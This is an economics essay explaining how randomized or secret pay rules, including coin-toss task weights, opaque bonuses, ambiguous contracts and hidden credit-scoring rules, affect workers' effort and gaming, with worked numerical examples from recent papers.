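exp[rβ(1 − k)(easy − hard)] = (λ − k) / (1 − kλ)

The product β(1 − k)(easy − hard) is how much more she earns if the coin picks her easy task than if it picks her hard one. She values an extra dollar more when the coin picks the hard task, and the left-hand side is how many times more. The right-hand side is how many times more she has to value it before the hard task is worth doing. If k is 0, the right-hand side is λ. Effort on the hard task then earns her money only when the coin picks that task, so those dollars must be worth 1.2 times as much to her to make up for work that is 1.2 times as tiring.

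In the example, the first equation sets her effort on the easy task plus 1.2 times her effort on the hard task equal to 1/2.2, or 0.455. By the second, she puts ln(1.2)/4, or 0.046, more effort into the easy task than the hard one. Together they give efforts of 0.231 on the easy task and 0.186 on the hard one. Under an announced contract paying 0.455 for each result, her aggregate effort is the same, but she puts all of it into the easy task.

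The gap shrinks as λ approaches 1. If Anna finds one task only 1% harder than the other, she puts 0.249 into the easy one and 0.246 into the hard one, whereas under an announced equal rate she would drop the hard task. Small mistakes about λ also do little harm. When λ rises from 1.19 to 1.21, her effort on the hard task falls only from 0.189 to 0.183, whereas under contract B Ben would have switched entirely from one task to the other.

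### How much the agent has to dislike risk

A person with an r of 4 is very cautious. The table shows the results for other values of r, again with λ = 1.2, β = 1 and k = 0.

| Risk aversion r | Certain sum worth as much as an even chance of $10,000 or nothing | Effort on easy task | Effort on hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.2 | $4,750 | 0.476 | 0 |
| 0.4 | $4,500 | 0.455 | 0 |
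| 1 | $3,800 | 0.306 | 0.124 |
| 2 | $2,830 | 0.256 | 0.165 |
| 4 | $1,690 | 0.231 | 0.186 |
| 20 | $350 | 0.212 | 0.202 |

If r is below about 0.40, the lottery doesn't get Anna to balance her effort. The gap in the second equation would be larger than her total effort, so she ignores the hard task and gambles that the coin will pick the easy one. The employer then has to compensate her for the risk without getting balanced effort in return. Ederer and colleagues prove that an announced scheme would be better for him.

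The threshold is not very demanding in this example. If Anna is just at the threshold and does only the easy task, she faces an even chance of about $4,550 or nothing. She would accept about $2,170 for certain instead, which is only about $100 less than the gamble's average. Many people would accept less. But if the hard task is twice as tiring as the easy one, r has to be above 2.1, which means Anna would take less than about $2,750 in place of the even chance of $10,000.

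Higher stakes also help. With k at 0, Anna works on both tasks only if

rβ² > (1 + λ) × ln λ

If the employer doubles β, the minimum r falls to a quarter, about 0.10, because both the pay per unit and the amount of work go up. An employer who pays mostly a fixed salary and draws lots over a small bonus shouldn't expect the draw to change much. That may matter for Bevan and Hood's proposal, since they assumed that hospital managers would be cautious. The managers' jobs sometimes depended on the ratings, which suggests that they had enough at stake, but a manager in no danger of losing her job might just guess which target will count.

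The employer can also strengthen the incentive to balance by making the two pay rules more different. In the next table, r is 4, λ is 1.2, and the two rates always add up to 1, which keeps aggregate effort at 0.455 in every row except the first.

| k | Rate for the task the coin picks | Rate for the other task | Effort on easy task | Effort on hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
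| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.436 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.263 | 0.160 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.231 | 0.186 |
| −0.5 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.209 | 0.204 |

If the coin toss makes one result count only twice as much as the other, Anna does almost nothing on the hard task, and once k is above about 0.51 she does nothing on it at all. However cautious she is, k has to be below 1/λ, or 0.83 here, for her to work on the hard task. Otherwise the hard task never pays enough more than the easy one to make up for the extra effort, even when its result counts more.

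In the last row, the employer deducts money for good work on the task not chosen by the coin flip, which would be hard to explain to a sales team. This scheme also makes pay depend heavily on luck in the results, and the employer has to weigh that drawback against the better balance between the tasks.

The coin should also be fair, because the employer is equally likely to have hired Anna or Ben. If it picked winning customers 60% of the time, Anna would put 0.287 into winning them and only 0.140 into keeping them. Ben would be fairly balanced but would favor his hard task, putting 0.232 into winning customers and 0.176 into keeping them.

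### When the coin makes less difference

The contrast with announced rates is weaker if the two tasks tire people in different ways, for example if a morning on the phone leaves someone fresh for paperwork. Ederer and colleagues allow for this with a number s, which is 1 if the tasks are perfect substitutes and 0 if doing one has no effect on how tiring the other is. Lemma 2 still holds as long as s times λ is at least 1. If λ is 1.2, s has to be at least about 0.83.

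When s is 0.5, Anna already works on both tasks under an announced equal rate, putting 48% as much effort into the hard one as into the easy one. The coin raises this to about 84%, which might still be worth having. But the employer gets some work on the hard task even without the coin, so he may decide that 48% is enough.

The coin doesn't balance effort either when each task can only succeed or fail. Suppose Anna has two clients who may or may not sign. A coin toss picks one, and she gets a bonus only if that client signs. An extra hour with the easier client raises her chance of the bonus by the same amount no matter how little time she has given the other. Splitting her time doesn't insure her, so she spends all of it on the easier client, even if she is very cautious.

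MacDonald and Marx studied tasks of this kind in 2001, and Ederer and colleagues point out that their own lottery would not balance effort across them. MacDonald and Marx proposed announcing a reward that depends on the two successes together, and linking the two more closely the more the principal needs both. Targets that a hospital either hits or misses look rather like Anna's two clients, though the comparison is less clear for a manager with dozens of targets.

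The model also doesn't cover agents who improve their measured results without doing better work. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) analyses agents who exploit classification rules in this way when a principal gives them several tests. In its model, randomizing the order of the tests never helps to deter manipulation. That result concerns the order of tests rather than their weights, so it doesn't settle whether a lottery over weights would also fail. But self-insurance only gives an agent a reason to raise the lower of two results, which the agent could do by inflating it.

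### Paying for the worse result

Ederer and colleagues compare the lottery only with linear announced contracts, but they acknowledge that an announced contract could always do better than the coin if any contract were possible. For any pair of results, the coin gives Anna a gamble between two payments. The employer could instead pay her the certain sum she considers just as good. Her incentives would be the same, and he would pay less on average because she would no longer need compensation for the risk.

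With an r of 4, a β of 1 and a k of 0, that certain payment is

pay = F − ¼ × ln[½ exp(−4 × result 1) + ½ exp(−4 × result 2)]

A sales representative would not want this formula in her contract, and the employer would have to know her r to write it. Ederer and colleagues left such formulas out as too complicated. They cite a 2015 experiment by Abeler and Jäger, in which people facing complex incentive schemes made more scattered choices, further from the best-paying ones, than people facing simple schemes.

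This is a good argument against the formula above, but a much simpler announced rule has a similar effect. As r increases, the formula approaches paying for whichever result is worse. If the employer just announces that he will pay 1 per unit of the worse result, and luck plays no part in the results, Anna and Ben each put 0.207 into each task. Neither gains anything by getting ahead on the easier one. This holds even if they aren't risk-averse and the employer doesn't know who finds which task difficult. With luck in the results, the balance wouldn't be perfect, since the worse result might just be unlucky, but the rule would still encourage agents to work on whichever task was lagging. Employees seem unlikely to find this rule more confusing than a lottery.

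The coin has one clear advantage over paying for the worse result, because when k is 0 the employer has to measure only the task that the coin picks instead of both. This matters more when a job has many tasks. Ederer and colleagues extend the model to a job with any number of tasks, where each agent dislikes one of them and the employer pays for a random selection.

Suppose there are ten tasks, an agent finds one of them 1.2 times as tiring as the rest, and the employer draws a single task at random and pays 5 per unit for it. Each task then earns 0.5 per unit on average, as it did when there were two. With an r of 4, the agent puts 0.049 into each of the other nine tasks and 0.040 into the one she dislikes. The lowest r at which she does any of the disliked task rises from 0.40 to about 0.67, so she has to be somewhat more cautious than before, but the employer has to check only a tenth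 of her work.

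## Keeping a fixed rule secret

A manager can make pay uncertain by fixing a rule and keeping it secret instead of tossing a coin. Whether this helps him depends on how the workers respond to not knowing the rule. Anna knew the odds of the coin toss, but someone who faces a secret rule might expect the average case, assume the worst, ask friends what happened to them, or try to work out why the manager is keeping quiet.

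### Silence about what each job is worth

Jehiel (2015), in *On Transparency in Organizations*, asks when a principal should commit to withholding some of what he knows. He proves that if a fully informed agent would act the same way in several different situations, the principal can do better than by telling the agent everything, except in coincidental cases that a slight change in the numbers would remove.

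Suppose Carl writes reports. Half go to regulators and half to customers, but they look the same to him, and only his manager knows which is which. Each unit of effort is worth 10 to the company on a regulator's report and 7 on a customer's. Head office has set a bonus formula that pays Carl more for the less valuable work, 4 per unit on regulators' reports and 6 on customers'. Effort costs him half the square of the units he puts in, so the number of units he chooses equals the bonus he expects per unit.

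If the manager tells Carl which report is which, Carl puts 4 units of effort into the regulator's and 6 into the customer's. From one report of each kind, the company gains 82, pays Carl 52 and keeps 30. If the manager says nothing, Carl expects to earn 5 per unit and puts 5 units into each. The company gains 85, pays him 50 and keeps 35. Silence moves one unit of Carl's effort from the customer's report to the regulator's, where the company needs it more.

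Now suppose both kinds of report pay 4. Carl puts 4 units into each, whether or not he knows which is which. Jehiel's theorem covers this situation. If head office raises the rate on customers' reports slightly, to 4.2, the company gains 0.32 by not telling Carl which is which. If head office lowers the rate to 3.8, the company loses 0.28 by not telling him. So a manager with many slightly different kinds of report can always find some that he should let Carl confuse, while telling him about the rest.

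Jehiel concludes that full transparency is generically not the best policy if the principal's information has more dimensions than the agent's action. Carl's manager knows two numbers about each report, its value and its bonus rate, but Carl chooses only one, his effort. Many different reports therefore get the same effort. In *Transparency in organization*, Jehiel applies the idea to a job where the hidden facts are the difficulty of the task and the quality of the monitoring. An easy task with poor monitoring might well get the same effort as a hard task with good monitoring.

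An earlier version, also titled *On transparency in organizations*, contains the broader claim that some non-transparency is optimal in virtually all organizational arrangements of interest. This may matter less in practice than it sounds. The gain of 0.32 is less than 1% of what the company keeps, and the manager has to hide the right things. If customers' reports paid 2, the company would keep 34 when he told Carl everything and 33 when he said nothing. Head office could also correct its formula. If it published rates of 5 and 3.5, the company would keep 37.25, more than it gets from silence.

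The scheme also depends on Carl believing that the manager keeps quiet about every report. When a report is for a customer, the manager is tempted to tell Carl, because that would raise Carl's effort from 5 to 6 and the company would keep 1 from the extra unit. Once Carl realises this, he takes silence to mean that the report is for a regulator, and he puts in only 4 units. The company then keeps 30 again. The manager therefore has to commit to silence, even about the reports where he would gain by speaking.

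### Bonuses that employees know only on average

Carl's manager took the pay rates as given, but the firm in Haupt and Hitzig's *Opaque Contracts* (2023) sets the payments and decides how to describe them. It sorts its employees into groups and tells each group what payments its members will receive, but not who will receive which. The payments within each group have to match the description.

In Haupt and Hitzig's example, a firm has two divisions of equal size. Because of taxes and administration, a dollar of bonus costs the firm four times as much in Division 0 as in Division 1. Each target an employee meets is worth 1 to the firm. The employees are somewhat risk-averse, and their effort equals the average of the square roots of the bonuses they think they might get. Haupt and Hitzig call effort the probability of meeting the target, but one of their values is above 1, so effort makes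 more sense as the average number of targets met.

If the firm is open, it pays 0.33 per target in Division 0 and 1.33 in Division 1. It can instead tell everyone that half of the staff will get 0.25 and the other half 2, which is true but leaves out that Division 0 will get all the small bonuses. The table also includes the most profitable scheme of this kind. An employee's benefit is his satisfaction from the bonus minus the cost of his effort, or zero if he refuses the job.

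| Scheme | Bonus in Division 0 | Bonus in Division 1 | Effort in Division 0 | Effort in Division 1 | Firm's profit per employee | Benefit in Division 0 | Benefit in Division 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.577 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Secret (Haupt and Hitzig's example) | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.598 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Secret (most profitable) | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.609 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

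The firm gains because people in Division 0 work harder in the hope of a bonus that it will pay only in Division 1, where bonuses are cheap. The most profitable scheme raises its profit by about 5%. People in Division 1 also gain, and the average employee is exactly as well off as under the open scheme, but people in Division 0 would have done better to refuse the job. Haupt and Hitzig similarly conclude that secrecy in ride-hailing apps raises drivers' average welfare but can make some drivers worse off.

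In that application, drivers decide how far to travel into the city to look for passengers, and the platform knows who tends to drive at busy times. If busy-time drivers simply earn the platform more per ride, it should tell each group its pay, because it wants the busy-time drivers to make more effort. For the same reason, Carl's head office would do best by publishing good rates. If the drivers differ only in how much it costs the platform to pay them, it should send everyone the same vague message. This might happen in New York, where platforms have to pay drivers for idle time, so each ride in a quiet period costs more. Haupt and Hitzig point out that a transparency law would change nothing in the first case, because the platform would tell drivers their pay anyway.

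A secret scheme can be worse for the firm than an open one if employees work out the rule. If people in Division 0 work out that they will get 0.25, their effort falls to 0.5, Division 1's effort rises to 1.41, and the firm's profit is only 0.541. Haupt and Hitzig assume that employees take the description at face value, because the bonus might depend on their division, their region, whether they work remotely, and so on. This seems plausible for a new driver, but less so in an office where people compare payslips, since one comparison would be enough to reveal the rule.

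### Why risk aversion helps the coin but not the secret

Haupt and Hitzig prove that the value of this kind of secrecy falls to zero as agents become more risk-averse. An even chance of a bonus of 0.25 or 2 averages 1.125. An employee with a risk aversion r of 1, measured as in the coin-toss model, would value that chance at about 0.78. The value drops to 0.42 with an r of 4 and to 0.28 with an r of 20. An employee as cautious as the last works almost as if he were sure to get the small bonus. The firm could get the same effort by openly promising him 0.25 plus a little extra, so it has nothing to gain by hiding the rule.

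If the employees in the example didn't mind risk at all, the firm would pay nothing in Division 0 and 4 in Division 1. Its profit would rise from 0.625 under the best open scheme to 1, a gain of 60%, compared with 5% for the somewhat risk-averse employees in the table.

This seems to contradict Ederer and colleagues, whose coin toss works only on people who dislike risk. The two cases differ in whether the agent can reduce the risk. Anna could do so by spending time on both tasks, which was what her employer wanted. An employee in Division 0 chooses only how hard to work, and working harder doesn't make the size of his bonus any more certain, so his dislike of risk just makes the bonus less attractive. An agent's dislike of risk therefore helps a principal who hides which work pays, but hurts one who hides how much the work pays.

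### A threat with no odds

The firm could also give no odds on which rule applies. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) studies a principal who announces several possible pay rules without saying which one applies. The agent judges each action by the rule that would be worst for him and picks the action with the best worst case. He is otherwise risk-neutral.

One of their examples fits the sales job. Suppose an employee can do nothing, look for new customers, look after old ones, or do both. Doing just one costs him 0.25 and gives him a 50% chance of success. Doing both costs 0.75 and guarantees one success, equally likely to be a new customer won or an old one kept. Either success is worth 2 to the firm.

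The best announced contract pays 1 for any success. The employee is left with 0.25 whether he does one task or both. In the model, he does both when he is indifferent, so the firm keeps 1. Now suppose the firm says it will pay 1.5 for only one kind of success, without saying which. If the employee only looks for new customers, he fears the firm is paying for old ones, and he expects to lose 0.25. If he does both tasks, he gets 0.75 on average under either rule, which just covers his effort. He therefore does both, and the firm keeps 1.25.

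Here the employee cannot infer the rule from the firm's motives. If he does both tasks, the firm expects to pay 0.75 under either rule, so it has no reason to prefer one. Dütting and colleagues require this indifference to make the threat credible, and they prove that the requirement costs the principal nothing. But the firm is indifferent only until the results arrive. Once the employee has won a new customer, the firm would prefer the rule that pays for old customers. It therefore has to settle the rule beforehand, and the employee has to trust that it has done so.

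The scheme also fails if the employee, not knowing the rule, thinks each possibility is equally likely. He then expects an average of 0.375 from looking for new customers only. After the cost of his effort, that leaves 0.125, which is more than the zero he gets from doing both.

Even an employee who always assumes the worst can avoid the effect of the secrecy by tossing a coin to decide which single task he does. He then expects 0.375 under either rule and is again left with 0.125. Dütting and colleagues prove that the principal can never gain from ambiguity if the agent can randomize like this. An employee who doesn't know the theorem might do something similar by alternating each week between finding new customers and looking after old ones.

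Ambiguity doesn't help the principal if the agent has only two possible actions, such as working or not working. If there are more actions and no outcome costs the principal money, the best ambiguous contract can earn the principal up to n − 1 times as much as the best announced one, where n is the number of actions. If some outcomes do cost money, this ratio has no upper limit. The principal usually gains by paying the agent less, but sometimes both gain. In one example the principal's profit rises from 3 to 4 and the agent's from 0 to 0.2, because the ambiguous contract makes a more productive action worthwhile.

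With some kinds of contract, the firm gains nothing from secrecy. Suppose it says it will pay a commission of either 10% or 20% of sales. The 10% rule never pays more, so the employee behaves as if the firm had announced 10%. But if the choice is between 15% of sales and $1,000 plus 5%, the first rule pays less when sales are below $10,000 and the second pays less above that. The employee has to guard against both, and the firm can use this. Dütting and colleagues prove that a class of contracts never lets the firm gain from secrecy if and only if no two contracts in it cross in this way.

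They conclude that linear contracts are ambiguity-proof, but by "linear" they mean pay proportional to a single number, the principal's reward. A contract that is linear in two results, with secret weights, isn't ambiguity-proof, because a rule that pays only for new customers and one that pays only for old customers cross, as in the sales example.

Real contracts seldom spell out their possible meanings this explicitly. Dütting and colleagues suggest university promotion standards as an example. An assistant professor knows that a reasonable research record brings promotion and an exemplary one brings more, but does not know where the thresholds are. It is hard to say how many universities withhold the thresholds deliberately.

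### Guessing a hidden score

People who face a secret scoring rule for loans may try to infer it from who got a loan. In Germany, for example, a campaign collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the credit-scoring company. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study what happens when such guesses are slightly wrong in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*.

Suppose applicants' credit scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those above 0 would repay a loan, and those below wouldn't. Anyone can raise his score by up to 2 points, for example by opening more credit cards, and would do so to get a loan, but this doesn't make him any likelier to repay. A bank that publishes its rule should require a score of 2. Everyone who starts above 0 then raises his score to 2 if necessary and the others give up, so the bank lends to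 exactly the applicants who would repay.

If the bank keeps this rule secret and applicants think the required score is 1.9, those who start between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores to 1.9, and those who start between 1.9 and 2 do nothing. The bank rejects both groups, which together make up about 95% of the people who would have repaid. Only 0.6% of applicants originally score between 1.9 and 2, where the true and guessed rules give different results, but strategic applicants raise their scores into that range.

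A guess that is too high does much less harm than one that is too low. If applicants think they need 2.1, those who start between 0 and 0.1 give up, and the bank loses only 8% of its good customers. Cautious applicants would therefore aim above their best guess, as would those who realise the bank has raised its threshold to allow for gaming. In Ghalme and colleagues' main experiments, applicants aim exactly at their best guess, which probably makes secrecy look worse than it would be with sensible borrowers.

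They define the price of opacity as the extra share of applicants the scorer misclassifies when it hides a rule instead of publishing it. In a simulation much like the example above, the increase was about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions. It was still about 30 points when they had seen a hundred or more, even though their guesses were almost perfect.

Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 records from Prosper, an American website for loans between individuals. They treated the site's own risk scores as correct and simulated how applicants would change details such as the amount of the loan. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 points when applicants had seen few decisions, and by 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, the hidden rule rejected about half of the creditworthy people it would have accepted if they had known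 the rule.

The simulation then let each user learn from the results of friends and friends of friends on the site. One user would have got a loan if she had done nothing. But nearly all her contacts had been unsuccessful, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and lost the loan. People with few connections also do badly because they have little to learn from. The responses are simulated, so they don't show how often real borrowers make such mistakes.

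Oddly, the lender in these experiments designs its rule for people who know it and then hides it. Ghalme and colleagues point out that hiding the rule also keeps the lender from knowing how applicants will respond. They show that a lender who could predict applicants' guesses about the rule could learn a good one for them, but predicting those guesses seems difficult for a bank.

The price of opacity can also be negative. Suppose the bank ignores gaming and sets the bar at 0. If it publishes the rule, everyone who starts above −2 gets a loan, including the 48% of applicants who start between −2 and 0 and won't repay. If it hides the rule and those applicants guess that the bar is −0.1, they all stop short of 0 and the bank rejects them. Secrecy can therefore fix a rule that ignores gaming, though it can ruin one that accounts for it, so the bank needs to know which kind it has.

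### Hiding who else is on the task

With several agents, the principal can publish the whole pay rule and hide from each agent only what the others are doing. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) study a lead scientist whose researchers investigate different points along a line from 0 to 1. She knows the answer at 0. The closer together two points are, the more likely they are to have the same answer, so she can check a researcher's report against one from a nearby point.

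Suppose there are two researchers, and answers at points 0.4 apart agree about 84% of the time. Finding the right answer costs a researcher $100 of effort, and one who shirks matches any other report half the time. The lead learns most if the researchers work at 0.4 and 0.8. If everyone knows the assignments, her best plan is to pay the first researcher for agreeing with her own answer and the second for agreeing with the first. Then neither researcher's pay depends on a colleague who might have no reason to work. She pays each researcher about $249 on average. She would pay each $200 if they all worked on the same point, so she is tempted to keep them close to what she already knows.

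Ichihashi and colleagues show that she can avoid most of this trade-off by telling each researcher only their own assignment. In 99% of cases she sends one researcher to 0.4 and the other to 0.8, and pays them nothing. In the other 1% she sends both to the same point, which is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8.

A researcher at her colleague's usual point knows her colleague is there too, and the lead pays her enough for matching the lead's own answer to make her work. A researcher at her own usual point thinks there is about a 0.5% chance that her colleague is there too, in which case she gets $40,000 if their reports agree. Working would then raise the chance of agreement from a half to certainty, so it is worth slightly more than $100 to her, and she works. The lead pays each researcher only a little over $200 on average and still covers the field almost as well as possible.

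The researchers can keep this belief even when they fully know the lead's motives, because they know the odds and the pay rules, and the lead has committed to both. But if the two researchers tell each other where they are, in 99% of cases they learn that nobody will be paid, and they can both stop working. Ichihashi and colleagues also list as obstacles the lead's limited funds and the difficulty of putting two people on exactly the same task.

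They also mention risk aversion, which could make the scheme fail. A researcher with an r of 1 would swap an even chance of $10,000 for $3,800. To her, a 0.25% chance of $40,000 is worth only about $25 of effort, and raising the bonus to $1 million would barely increase that.

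## Discretion, commitment and trust

The lead scientist's scheme works only if her researchers believe that she will make the draw she described. Anna has to believe the same about the coin that decides which of her results earns more. If the employer tosses it in front of her, she can see that he has kept his promise. If he tosses it in his office, he may toss it again when he dislikes the outcome, or wait for her results and then report whichever side is cheaper. Such manipulation does surprisingly little harm to her incentives as long as both can see the results and he must use one of two pay rules that she knows. It does much more harm when only he sees the results or knows the rules.

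### Before, during or after the work

Suppose the employer tells Anna that he will pay $10,000 per unit for one of her results, either winning customers or keeping them, and nothing for the other. Ederer and colleagues compare three ways he might choose between them. With the promised coin toss, he fixes the odds before she works. With what they call interim randomization, he promises no odds and privately picks which one to pay for while she is working, before he sees any results. With ex post discretion, he picks after seeing the results.

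An employer who chooses which task to reward while Anna is working doesn't know which result will be lower, because he can't tell whether he has hired Anna or Ben. If both kinds of worker expected him to favour winning customers, both would shift effort towards it. He would then expect to pay less by rewarding keeping customers, so he would do that instead. The reverse would happen if they expected him to favour keeping customers. Even odds are the only expectation that gives him no reason to surprise them. Because Anna and Ben are equally likely and lean in opposite directions, he then expects the same result on both tasks and doesn't mind which he rewards. Anna therefore makes the same choice as with the promised coin.

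Ederer and colleagues prove that this is the only stable outcome, so the employer doesn't have to commit to the odds. The odds are exactly even only because the two kinds of worker are equally common. If 70% of applicants were like Anna, he would pay for keeping customers about 52% of the time. If he knew he had hired Anna, and she knew that he knew, he would pay for it about 55% of the time, and she would split her effort exactly evenly.

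An employer who waits for the results will pay for whichever is lower. An announced promise to pay for the worse result has the same effect, but here he only has to commit to the two rules, because paying for the lower result saves him money. Balancing her effort still insures Anna against his choice, as it did against the coin. She also has a second reason to do it, because the more she concentrates on winning customers, the more likely that result is to be the better one, and the less likely he is to pay for it.

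The table uses the earlier figures, with a risk aversion of 4 and a hard task that is 1.2 times as tiring. It adds luck to each result, with a standard deviation of 0.14, a value that Ederer and colleagues use in their calculations. The risk premium covers both the luck and the uncertainty about the rule. Profit is what the employer keeps if he values balance at a δ of 3 and sets the fixed sum just high enough for Anna to take the job.

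| When the employer picks the rule | Effort on easy task | Effort on hard task | Risk premium | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Anna works, by a promised coin toss | 0.231 | 0.186 | $410 | $530 |
| Privately, while she works | 0.231 | 0.186 | $410 | $530 |
| After seeing the results | 0.217 | 0.198 | $280 | $710 |

Waiting for the results cuts the gap between the two efforts from 0.046 to 0.019 and the risk premium by about a third. The risk falls because the lower of two results varies less than either result alone. Anna's pay is very high only if both results are good, which is rare. Both schemes are riskier than an announced equal rate, which would get the same aggregate effort from her, all on the easy task, with a risk premium of about $165. In this example, both opaque schemes leave the employer more than the roughly $450 he would get from the best menu of announced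 linear contracts, even though the rates in the table aren't the best he could choose.

The advantage of discretion over the coin depends on how much luck affects results. Without luck, Anna would put 0.207 into each task. If luck were five times as large as in the table, the employer's choice would depend almost entirely on it, and her efforts would return to 0.231 and 0.186. Discretion therefore works best where results follow effort closely, or where the same luck affects both results, as when a recession makes customers harder to win and to keep.

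Discretion can also work where a coin toss fails, as with Anna's two clients, who may or may not sign. Suppose she has ten hours, and each hour raises the chance of signing by six percentage points for the easier client and five for the harder one. If a coin picks which client counts for her bonus, she spends all her time on the easier one and has a 30% chance of the bonus. If the employer picks afterwards, he will name a client who didn't sign if there is one, so she gets the bonus only if both sign. She then spends five hours on each and has a 7.5% chance. The employer has to offer a bonus four times as large to give her the same average pay, but she works on both clients. Ederer and colleagues point out that this kind of discretion could reproduce the best contract in MacDonald and Marx's model, with less power to commit than the model assumes.

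When Ederer and colleagues assume other forms of risk aversion and luck than those in their main model, both schemes still push a cautious agent towards balance, but discretion doesn't always push harder. They also suggest that an employer who learns during the year what matters most could use discretion to reward it. For example, if a rival cut its prices and keeping existing customers became vital, he could reward that. But the employer in the table picks whichever rule is cheaper, so he would reward the more important task only by accident. To do it deliberately, he needs a reason to pay more than he has to, such as wanting Anna to believe him next year.

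### Managers who spend someone else's money

Discretion helps in this model because the employer is stingy and pays Anna for her worse result. A middle manager who pays bonuses out of the company's budget and has to work with Anna afterwards may prefer to be kind and pay for her better result.

Kindness reverses the incentive, because if Anna is sure that the manager will pay for her better result, she works only on winning customers, leaving luck aside. She puts in a full unit of effort, more than twice her aggregate effort under the coin toss, and gets $10,000 on top of her fixed sum. This work is worth $2,500 to the company, whose δ is 3.

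Usually Anna won't be sure whether her manager is mean or kind. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she faces the same gamble as with the coin and makes the same choice. If she thinks the chance of a kind manager is below 45%, she splits her effort evenly. At 75% she puts 0.381 into the easy task and 0.061 into the hard one, and above 84% she drops the hard task. A firm that relies on discretion to stop gaming therefore needs to consider whose money the manager is spending. Giving managers a fixed bonus pot that they must spend in full would also weaken the deterrent, because they would no longer save anything by paying for the worse result.

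### When Anna can't check

Ederer and colleagues conclude that an agent still balances her effort under a coin toss if she suspects that the principal will wait for the results before choosing which one to reward. The suspicion gives Anna even more reason to balance, but it also makes her want more fixed pay. If the employer promises a fair coin and secretly pays for the lower result instead, her average performance pay falls from about $2,090 to $1,270. Had she expected this, she would have asked for about $680 more in fixed pay. So an employer who can't prove that his coin is fair may have to offer higher fixed pay even if it is, and one whom workers wrongly trust can underpay them for some time.

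Catching him can be hard. If he pays for the lower result 60% of the time instead of 50%, Anna would need records of about 150 draws to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the draws weren't fair. With one draw a month, that would take more than twelve years.

All of this assumes that Anna and the employer agree on her results, and that she could take him to court if he used a third rule. But many bonuses depend on a supervisor's impression of the work. If the employer can say that both results were poor, he saves money by saying so, whatever Anna did. A worker who expects this makes no effort. Announced rates have the same weakness if only the employer sees the results. But if Anna keeps her own sales records, she can work out what she is owed under an announced rate. She can't do this under a secret rule, because the employer can always say that something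 else counted this year.

Secrecy also lets a manager favour someone. Suppose that Anna and Ben are each paid for one of two tasks, chosen by a private coin toss, and the manager likes Ben. She pays him for his better result and Anna for her worse one, and tells each of them that this was how the coin fell. Both did equally good work, putting 0.231 into the task they found easy and 0.186 into the other, but Ben gets about 25% more.

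If they work out what she is doing, Anna splits her effort evenly and Ben drops the task he finds hard. So Ben, the favourite, games the scheme and Anna doesn't, which people who worry about favouritism may not expect. Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel, who modelled favouritism in 1996, counted arbitrary rewards and poor job assignments among its costs. They also recognised that supervisors want authority over their staff, so a firm has to weigh those costs against this wish and may not want to remove supervisors' discretion completely.

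### Making the draw believable

The easiest remedy is to choose the pay rule by a public draw. The employer publishes the two rules and the odds at the start of the year, and someone tosses a coin in front of everyone at the end. Tossing the coin after the work is done is safer, since nobody can leak a result that doesn't exist yet. An employer who doesn't trust his own staff to toss fairly could use something neither side controls, such as whether the last digit of a named lottery result is odd or even.

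A public draw doesn't help with a fixed secret rule, but the employer could write down the weights and leave them in a sealed envelope with a lawyer, who opens it when the results are in. Anna then knows that he chose the weights before he saw her results, but she can't tell whether he chose them with Ben in mind. Once the envelope is open, the employer needs different weights for the next year, or the scheme becomes transparent. Publishing last year's coin toss, however, reveals nothing about this year's. Publication afterwards therefore suits a lottery much better than a rule that the employer wants to reuse.

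An outside auditor can confirm, without revealing a secret rule, that the employer applied the same rule to everyone and paid what it required. The workers then have to trust the auditor, who probably works for a firm that the employer chose and pays. Nobody will learn from her report whether the rule was sensible.

If the results are a matter of judgment, drawing the criteria fairly does little to keep the employer honest, and his main reason to be honest is to keep his workers' trust. Ederer and colleagues mention economic models of self-enforcing contracts, in which a principal can usefully pay for things that both sides see but no court could verify. He pays because he will lose the relationship if he doesn't.

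Suppose that a worker's trust is worth $3,000 a year to an employer, or $30,000 at 10% interest, and that the employer has promised the worker a $10,000 bonus. If she is certain to notice cheating, he would lose $30,000 to save $10,000, so he pays. If her chance of noticing is below one in three, he does better by cheating. A secret rule lowers that chance, and so weakens his reason to be honest just when she most depends on his honesty. Reputation works better for a large employer whose workers talk to one another, because he loses the trust of many people if one fraud is discovered.

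Some experimental evidence suggests that people accept a bad outcome more easily when it results from chance than when someone else chose it. In experiments that Sally Blount published in 1995, people were more willing to accept a small share of a sum of money if a random device had set the split than if a person who stood to gain had set it. The participants were dividing money, not working for it, so the experiments provide little evidence about effort. But they suggest that a visible lottery may cause less resentment than a manager's choice that leads to the same pay.

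### Freelancers under a secret score

In the models, workers know which criteria might count, but not which will. Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied a platform where workers didn't know even the possible criteria. The platform, which matches skilled freelancers with clients, introduced a secret algorithm to score the freelancers. Rahman registered as a user and spent more than three years interviewing, observing and collecting documents. According to Gaskell's summary of the study, *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, he interviewed both freelancers and clients, and read the company's announcements and discussion forums.

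One stated aim of the new score was to distinguish between freelancers. Rahman studied how they reacted to the secrecy, and his findings show how people behave when their income depends on a score they can't work out. He didn't study whether the secrecy reduced gaming, so the findings can't show whether the remedy worked.

The freelancers cared about the score because it affected which clients and projects they could get, but they couldn't adapt to its criteria because they couldn't identify them. Some experimented with ways to raise it, while others did less on the platform. Rahman found that their response depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had already dropped. According to Gaskell's summary, many were very anxious that their score would fall without explanation, especially those who had seen this happen and those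 who needed the income.

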